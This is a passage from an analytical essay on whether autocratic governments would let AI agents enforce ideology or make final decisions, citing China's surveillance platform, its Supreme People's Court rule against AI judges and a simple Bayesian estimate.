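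Police and party officials chose what the platform counted as suspicious, such as using certain phone apps, and they could change the list. The platform did not pursue an ideology of its own, but the officials' control over it did nothing to protect the people it named. The case supports the view that autocrats will give software great influence over their subjects, but it is no reason to think they will let software influence them.

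Even there, the party needed a great many people. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the party's control rests on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations as well as on risk scores. It also warns that countries that buy such systems ready-made may find them hard to remove later, whoever is in power. A surveillance network could therefore outlast the regime that bought it, but the next government could use it to enforce entirely different beliefs.

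### Principle or bad software

Rulers may be keeping the final decision for themselves only because today's AI makes too many mistakes, in which case they would hand it over as AI improved. Kazakhstan's use of the word "pilot" and China's worries about security fit this explanation, since governments test and secure technology they hope to use more.

China's Supreme People's Court has made the clearest statement against letting AI decide, telling the country's courts in December 2022 that AI must never replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its results only for reference and remain responsible for the verdict. The rule suggests a lasting reason to keep people in charge, since a government can punish a judge for a bad decision and can't do much to a machine. But the court could withdraw the rule as easily as it issued it, and nobody yet knows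 how it would treat a system that made fewer mistakes than its judges.

The pressure to use more AI is strong. China's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* calls for faster adoption in almost every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. Officials who have to meet such targets will probably let agents do more each year, and may check less of the agents' work. The Chinese guidelines allow for this, because officials can move an action from human control to authorised use and keep the right to take it back.

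No government has an autonomous ideological agent, but this is weak evidence that autocrats would reject one, because nobody can yet build a useful one. Today, a ruler who wanted such an agent would act much like one who feared it, though they might differ in small ways. For example, a ruler who wanted to bind his successors could start with ordinary software by forbidding future officials to change the model that censors schoolbooks.

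Suppose an observer begins with a 20 percent estimate that a particular ruler would want such an agent if it worked. Suppose also that a ruler of this kind would have had a 30 percent chance of taking some visible step towards it by now, and that other rulers would never take one. If the observer sees no such step, the estimate falls to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15 percent.

The estimate should fall by less if the ruler could have taken the step in secret, and by more if the software becomes reliable and he still leaves his officials free to change it.
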